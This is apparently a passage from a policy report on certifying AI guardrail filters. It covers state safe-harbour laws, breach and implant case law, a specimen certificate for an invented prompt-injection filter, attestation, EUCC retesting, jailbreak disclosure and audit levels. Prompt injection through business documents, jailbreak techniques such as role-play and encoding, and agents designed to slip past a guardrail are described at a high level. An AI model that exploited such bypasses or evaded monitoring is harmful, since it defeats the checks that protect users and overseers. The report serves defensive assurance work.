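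The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects Ohio's *House Bill 628* (2026) to affect very few civil cases in the near term because the technology is so new.

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) takes a narrower approach. A company can show a court that its AI model was verified, but only in a private lawsuit about a risk that the verification covered. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. In enforcement cases brought by the state, verification creates no "presumption, inference or defense". Legislators soon replaced this section with one that has similar terms and later dates (Connecticut General Assembly, bill analysis, 2026). The new bill, *HB 5222*, became Public Act 26-100 (FastDemocracy, 2026).

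Virginia's law, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as the first to advance its model, only requires a legislative commission to evaluate that model. The Minnesota Legislature has also considered a bill to license verification organisations.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits rather than rewarding companies that get them. It makes the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), which also describes a draft federal bill that would require audits twice a year. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists SB 315 as enacted. These audits cover developers' compliance with safety rules, so a company that only sells guardrails would not need one.

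### Heartland, Target and the card industry's standard

Contracts require companies that handle payment cards to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, passed an assessment by the security company Trustwave in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland announced that thieves had broken into its systems, and they turned out to have taken data from more than 100 million cards.

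Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies that March and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. A Visa executive said no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. This may well have been true, because an assessment covers a short period and a company can let its security slip afterwards. But it made the certificate nearly useless as a defence, because Visa's rules protected companies from fines only if they were still fully compliant when the breach happened, and investigators decided that afterwards. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa's card issuers. In 2018 two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave to recover $30 million they had paid out, a claim that Trustwave disputed.

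A guardrail certificate with a similar condition could fail to protect its holder just as easily. If protection depended on running the exact evaluated configuration at the moment of the attack, an automatic classifier update might be enough to remove it. Under Ohio's 2018 law, compliance with the card standard counts only if the company also conforms to another listed framework.

Target, the American retailer, said it had been certified as meeting the payment card security standard in September 2013, two months before thieves began stealing data from 40 million cards. In March 2014 two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave, alleging that Trustwave had failed to find or report weaknesses in Target's systems. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced data security to it. The banks withdrew their claims within weeks, so no court decided whether an assessor has any legal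 duty to banks that rely on its work. Target's certificate did not end the litigation against it, and it later agreed to pay banks about $39 million.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The courts went much further in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to put the CE mark on its implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland had visited the company several times, but always by appointment, and maintained that PIP had deceived it.

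In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But they did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany that year, while the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent in 2021. EU rules now require certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits.

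By analogy, a guardrail certifier might not have to search for every new attack, but it would be in a weak legal position if it learned of a working bypass and left the certificate in place. The analogy is imperfect because TÜV Rheinland was performing a task set by EU law, and a laboratory that a vendor hires voluntarily might owe less to people with whom it has no contract.

### False compliance reports

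A certificate is a poor defence if the assessment behind it never took place. In March 2026 an anonymous publication accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of giving customers fabricated evidence and steering them to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied this, saying independent auditors issued the reports and it only supplied templates and software. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, parted ways with it in April. The allegations concern reports on companies' security practices, not tests of guardrails, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

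Assessors can also be victims of deception. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding security gaps in a cloud platform from its outside assessors. The charges are unproven.

A false report would not help a company under Ohio's 2018 law, which requires the company to show that its programme actually conformed. Under the Ohio bill on AI, a vendor could still benefit from a false report if it had not itself misled the verifier.

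### Minimum effort or better practice

Critics call a certificate a compliance shield when a company uses it to deflect blame regardless of how well the product works. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis argues that once a product is certified, its developer has little financial reason to do more than the certifier requires, which leads to "check-the-box" safety. It also argues that customers have a reason not to look for problems, since those who know about them could face claims of intentional misconduct, and that certifiers competing for business may lower their standards.

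Suppose a guardrail vendor could spend $50,000 to close a bypass that would otherwise cost other people $400,000. If the vendor is liable for those losses, it saves $350,000 by closing the bypass. If a certificate protects it from liability, it has no financial reason to do so unless it fears losing customers.

Supporters reply that many companies do very little now, so a minimum standard would be an improvement. A small vendor may not worry much about a $10 million judgment it could never pay, but it may work hard for a certificate that wins customers. Clear standards also let a company know in advance what to do, which under negligence law it often learns only after something has gone wrong. The academics and civil society experts who backed the original SB 813 argued that independent experts could update standards faster than government agencies.

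Companies and certifiers also need some reward for taking part. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) concluded that neither will invest in certification unless they expect demand for it. CBIA, Connecticut's main business lobby, made a similar complaint about the state's pilot in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), arguing that companies have little reason to join without "a true legal safe harbor".

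Nobody appears to have measured whether Ohio's 2018 law reduced data breaches, or whether any safe harbour has improved AI safety. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) studied American states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national standards. The gap between a state's treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. This supports both sides of the safe harbour debate, because it suggests that professionals move towards whatever standard the law sets, including those who were previously doing more.

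Studies of hospital data security are less encouraging. Many American states excuse an organisation from announcing a data loss if the data were encrypted. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2011) found no fall in publicised losses at hospitals that used encryption, and more losses through insider fraud and missing equipment. These hospitals may have differed from the others in ways the study could not capture, but the result is consistent with people becoming less careful once they have the approved safeguard. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018) found that hospitals that had formally declared that they met a federal standard for electronic records had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year.

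On this evidence, the value of a strong safe harbour depends on its standard, and guardrails do not yet have an accepted one. California's approach carries less risk, because a court can give a careful audit more weight than a superficial one. The Texas law also usefully rewards companies for finding their own violations. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for a different group, the auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith, with protections designed so that injured people can still recover their losses.

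### No ruling on a guardrail certificate

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a company was entitled to rely on a guardrail certificate. Few certificates have been issued, and California and Connecticut have not yet started their schemes.

The closest regulatory decision concerns a vendor's own claims about a detector of AI-written text, rather than a guardrail. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general content, because the developers had trained the classifier mainly on academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that forbids it to make such claims without reliable evidence. A guardrail vendor that advertised a certified miss rate without naming the content tested could face a similar complaint, even if the laboratory had measured the rate correctly.

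## What a guardrail certificate could state

Workado's accuracy claim would have been easier to defend if it had named the kind of writing it was based on. Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments already issue certificates that give the measured value, its uncertainty, the method and how long the result stays valid. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a similar certificate for AI, in a signed file that software can read. The file would name the model, version and test data, and give a confidence interval and a "recalibrate-by" date.

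*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an upper limit on the probability of failure for a stated range of inputs. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside that range, so the running system needs a way to recognise and flag them.

### A specimen certificate

Larch Filter is an invented product that looks for hidden instructions in business documents, such as the forged invoice in the accounts department. Nobody appears to have issued a certificate like this one for a real guardrail, so the costs are reasoned guesses. The first half identifies the product and how customers must install it:

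| Line | Certificate text | Failure it answers | Cost to the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Larch Filter 3.1, with the model's hash | The vendor replaces the classifier but keeps the version number | Must keep old versions available and announce every change |
| Policy | Full text attached: block document text that gives orders to an AI system | Buyer and laboratory disagree about what counts as a miss | Attackers and rivals can read it |
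| Harm types | Indirect prompt injection only | Buyer assumes that a good score on violent content also covers fraud | Gives up broader advertising claims |
| Languages | English and German | Buyer applies English results to other languages | Pays for a test set in each language |
| Threshold | 0.62, in blocking mode | Customer runs a weaker setting or only logs attacks | Customers who tune the filter lose the certificate's cover |
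| Placement | Screens every attachment and tool result before the model reads it | Some traffic bypasses the filter | Must supply an installation guide and test files |
| Timeout | Blocks the document if there is no verdict in two seconds | Attacks get through while the service is overloaded | Needs spare capacity, since outages stop customers' work |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights gives a different hash, so a customer with a copy of the file can check that it is the one the laboratory tested.

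The second half gives the evidence and its limits:

| Line | Certificate text | Failure it answers | Cost to the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test population | Invoices, e-mails and contracts of up to 2,000 words from eight firms; attacks newly written by the laboratory | Product has already seen the test in training | Pays for new material that it may not see |
| Sample, per language | 600 separately written attacks; 2,000 harmless documents | Laboratory counts rewordings as independent attacks | Largest part of the laboratory's bill |
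| Miss rate | English: 6 misses, so at most 2.0%. German: 15 misses, so at most 3.9% | An average hides the weaker language | Must publish the German result |
| False-block rate | English: 12 wrong blocks, so at most 1.0%. German: 20, so at most 1.5% | Product passes by blocking everything | Can't set the filter as strictly as it likes |
| Attacker effort | Four testers, 80 hours each; one repeatable bypass, found after 210 hours of work in total | Buyer takes a fixed test as proof against adaptive attackers | Testers' fees and an awkward line for the sales team |
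| Exclusions | Images, encoded text, instructions split between files, secret backdoors | Buyer assumes the certificate covers everything | Gives competitors a list of gaps |
| End of validity | Six months after issue; any change outside the approved update procedure; a published bypass still working after 30 days | Certificate outlives the product it describes | Pays for regular retests and may lose the certificate during a sale |

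The four percentages are 95% upper bounds, rounded up, and apply to documents like those in the test. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. For 95% confidence in all four together, a laboratory would have to calculate each at 98.75%, which would raise the English miss-rate bound from 2.0% to about 2.4%.

The bypass does not have to prevent certification. Common Criteria also allows residual vulnerabilities that only a stronger attacker could exploit. A buyer learns that skilled people needed weeks of combined work to bypass the filter, which is more useful than a claim that they failed. But once someone publishes the method, the next attacker needs no skill, so publication starts a 30-day deadline.

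If each attack takes an hour to write and check, and the laboratory charges $100 an hour, the 1,200 attacks would cost $120,000 and the four testers another $32,000. Two tests a year would cost about $300,000, not including the cost of checking the harmless documents. A large cloud provider could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Halving the number of attacks would save money but loosen the bounds.

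### Hidden and rotating tests

A test set stays useful only while vendors haven't seen it, and it is hard to keep secret when testing a cloud service. The laboratory has to send its attacks to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could record them. One use may therefore spoil the set, even if the laboratory never publishes it. A product that runs on the laboratory's own machines avoids this problem.

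Rotation has worked elsewhere. Young points to LiveBench, a benchmark for language models that adds questions from recent sources every month. Apollo's second set of attacks on Anthropic's classifier is a small example of rotation for guardrails. Nobody appears to run a permanent scheme like this for guardrail certificates.

New test attacks make results harder to compare over time. If Larch Filter misses 1% of attacks in March and 2% in September, the filter may be worse or the new attacks may be harder. To find out which, the laboratory could run an unchanged reference filter on both sets. If the reference filter's miss rate also doubles, harder attacks are the more likely explanation.

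### Retesting after a change

The aviation standard DO-330 covers the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft systems. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), it defines which changes to a tool require a new approval. The old approval does not carry over until the applicant shows that the change is harmless. The paper recommends that AI governance documents likewise name the events that end their validity, set a maximum age and identify who must start the review.

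A guardrail scheme could copy a rule in force under EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change is "major" if it may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. Major changes require re-evaluation, while minor ones go through a lighter maintenance procedure. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The regulation lists closing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so retraining a classifier to stop a bypass would probably count.

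That rule could require almost continuous re-evaluation of a classifier that changes every few weeks. EUCC provides an alternative by allowing a certificate to also cover the vendor's procedure for issuing patches. Under the rules reproduced by Lexaris, the certification body can then review whether the vendor followed that procedure. For Larch Filter, the approved procedure might be to rerun an agreed test, publish both error rates and send the new model to the laboratory for spot checks.

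Someone would still have to decide how much change is acceptable. An update could stay within a limit on the share of verdicts that differ between the old and new versions and still perform much worse in one language. For example, if an update changes the verdict on 1% of the 1,200 attacks, and all 12 are English attacks that the old version caught, English misses triple from 6 to 18. Limits on each error rate in each language would work better.

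A filter can also become less effective without changing, because attackers improve. Under EUCC, the certification body can order a reassessment of an unchanged product when the threats change. It then confirms the certificate or withdraws it, and if it withdraws it, it may issue a new one with a different scope.

Brundage and colleagues want "live certification", in which audit conclusions automatically lapse or drop to a lower status when their assumptions stop holding. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a related control for AI services: a signed release record that links test results, thresholds, approval and an expiry date. Both are proposals, though EUCC's rules already contain part of the idea.

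### Proving which filter is running

A customer of a cloud service can't calculate the hash of a model on someone else's computer. Remote attestation might solve this. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading its memory. The hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result so that outsiders can check it.

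Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a test result to the model a customer later uses:

1. The vendor sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the laboratory sends its encrypted test code and prompts. Neither side sees the other's material.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and prompts. The statement goes into a public log.
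3. When a customer sends a request, a second enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the one in the log. It then signs a statement linking the customer's prompt and the reply to the test result.

This would also protect hidden prompts from a cloud vendor. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype worked, but the enclave produced only about 1.8 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but its price table lists $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 seems to compare the two kinds of processor without the enclave, which roughly doubles the price.

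The researchers expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The overhead may also affect a guardrail less than a chatbot, because a guardrail's verdict is often only a word or two. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations on graphics processors with enclaves, but only for small systems not in production.

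In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) test a way to check whether an agent's developer really ran the guardrail it advertises. They put an open-source guardrail in an enclave, alongside a program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Each reply can come with a signed proof that the guardrail ran. In simulations, the checks caught every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the proof or the reply. The design should catch such simple tampering, so the result shows that the software works, but not that the enclave would withstand a skilled attacker.

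Guardrail checks and replies were 25% to 38% slower inside the enclave. The rented computer cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, but that is still a small sum for most businesses.

A valid proof can accompany a harmful reply. In a test by Jin and colleagues, the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would have been just as valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

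In their set-up, the program in the enclave called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, so the proof covered the code that made the call but not the model itself. Such a proof could confirm the hash on Larch Filter's certificate only if the classifier itself ran inside an enclave.

Attestation also moves trust to other organisations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation depends on the enclave's design, the hardware maker and an up-to-date list of approved software. If a certifier suspended version 3.1 of a guardrail but forgot to remove it from the list, customers would keep receiving valid proofs for that version.

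### Incident reports and public suspension

EUCC already has a procedure for handling vulnerabilities in certified products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires a certificate holder that confirms an exploitable vulnerability to report it to the certification body, which informs the national authority. If the certificate is suspended, the vendor must tell its customers and faces restrictions on how it promotes the product, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the suspension on its website. If the certificate's scope shrinks, the certification body must withdraw the certificate and issue a new one, so a vendor cannot quietly drop a weak feature from the scope.

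A guardrail scheme would need a different definition of an incident. Larch Filter's certificate allows for some misses, so a single missed attack is no reason to suspend it. A technique that works repeatedly is much more serious. When Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such techniques, it wrote that there was no agreed way to describe their severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

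Reporting only to the vendor has drawbacks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that keep findings secret, and companies with an incentive to play problems down. Researchers may also break a company's terms of use just by testing its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have first-hand experience, but also an interest in better terms for people who do this work. A certifier could accept reports itself and require certified vendors to permit good-faith testing.

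When a filter's certificate is suspended, a customer that switches the filter off may have nothing to replace it with, and a filter with one known weakness is usually better than none. The suspension notice should therefore describe the kind of attack that exploits the weakness and suggest a temporary measure, such as having a person approve all payments to new accounts.

### Four levels of assurance

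A certificate could also state how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could still escape the auditors | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
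| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

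The levels measure confidence in the auditors' conclusion, as Common Criteria's assurance levels do, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A certificate would have to print the conclusion beside the level to avoid the confusion that surrounded EAL4.

When Brundage and colleagues published the framework in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by about the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The cost figures are loose estimates, and auditing one filter should take less work than auditing a company that trains models.

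Larch Filter's certificate is closest to AAL-1, because it relies mainly on tests over a short period. Checking that customers receive the tested model is part of AAL-2. Auditors can already switch classifiers off at AAL-1. This would be particularly useful for guardrails, since it lets auditors measure what the filter adds to the model's own refusals.

### FAR.AI's pass mark

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out a different kind of requirement, the non-profit FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It applies to a complete AI service and covers five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each area has 72 harmful requests. A service fails the standard if any single attack technique gets usable help with at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in an area.

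To save money, the testers first try each technique on 8 requests, then on 24 others, and drop it if it fails on more than half at either stage. They use only fixed techniques, such as role-play or encoded text, alone or in combination. They exclude techniques that adapt to the service's replies because those would cost too much to run at this scale.

The FAR.AI standard is based on the most successful attack technique, whereas Larch Filter's certificate reports an average for each language. The average can be good even if one technique always works, like the poems in the earlier example, and a test against the FAR.AI standard would catch this. But a service can meet that standard and still miss half of all attacks, if every technique works half the time. A good certificate would report both measures.

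The 75% mark is also more lenient than it looks, because the software that decides whether each attack succeeded missed about 24% of the attacks that human judges counted as successful. If it missed the same share for every technique, a technique would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. The criteria include no harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would pass.

Timm and colleagues state that a pass does not guarantee security, but that a failure shows a service lacks defences other developers already use. FAR.AI applied the standard to seven models in mid-2026, but not as a certificate for separate guardrail products.

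### The filter or the whole application

Certifying a filter is economical because one laboratory can test Larch Filter once and thousands of customers can use the result. Testing every customer's complete application would cost far more, and most small firms could not afford it.

The drawback is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an audit is accurate about the part it examined but misleading about the whole. Their examples include a relaxed filter threshold, a new tool for an agent, and safe components that become unsafe when connected. The accounts department needs to know whether a forged invoice can trigger a payment, and a certificate for the complete assistant would come much closer to establishing that.

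Certificates for separate filters are also difficult to combine. Suppose an application uses two filters and each misses 2% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.04% of attacks get past both. If nobody has measured the overlap, a certifier can promise only 2%, because both filters might miss the same attacks. Eslamimehr gives a formula for cases in between, where γ is the share of attacks that exploit a shared weakness and each ε is one filter's miss rate on the rest:

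joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂

If both filters use the same open-weight model, and 1% of attacks exploit a weakness in that model, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004, or about 1.04%. A third filter built on the same model would lower the bound only to about 1.00%. Replacing one filter with a product built on a different model could help much more, but a buyer can do that only if certificates name the underlying model.

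When a new smartcard uses a certified chip, evaluators check only how the card uses the chip. A guardrail customer could make a similar compromise by sending a harmless test file through every route into the application, including e-mail, uploads and tool results, and confirming in the log that the filter blocked it each time. This test takes an afternoon and would reveal an unscreened route or a filter in log-only mode. It wouldn't show how the model behaves when the filter misses something, so an assistant that can make large payments still needs a test of the complete system.

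### A pass mark or published numbers

Larch Filter's certificate has no general pass mark. The laboratory vouches for the numbers, and buyers decide whether those numbers are good enough. A pass mark would be easier to use, especially for a small firm without security staff, and a government could write it into its purchasing rules. China's standard for generative AI services shows that regulators can set pass marks for both kinds of error.

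A pass mark makes tiny differences decisive. Larch Filter missed 6 of 600 English attacks, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate just under 2.0%. One more miss would have raised the bound to about 2.2%. Under a 2% pass mark, the vendor's certificate would depend on the label of a single document, and the vendor would have a strong reason to dispute that label. Vendors would also gain little from improving a filter that already passes.

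It may be too early to choose a number anyway. Developers have already invested heavily in safeguards against biological misuse, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them. It makes seven recommendations towards a common standard.

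Publishing results without a pass mark doesn't guarantee that buyers can use them. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, removed the products' names when it released version 0.5 of its jailbreak resistance test, but plans to include them in version 1.0. The test uses only single messages in English, and its automated scoring is, in the group's view, too inaccurate for high-stakes decisions.

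For now, independently checked numbers seem the better choice for guardrails, and buyers can still set their own pass marks. A firm that processes only English invoices could require a false-block rate of at most 1% and ignore the German results. A bank might reject Larch Filter because a skilled team got past it in 210 hours.
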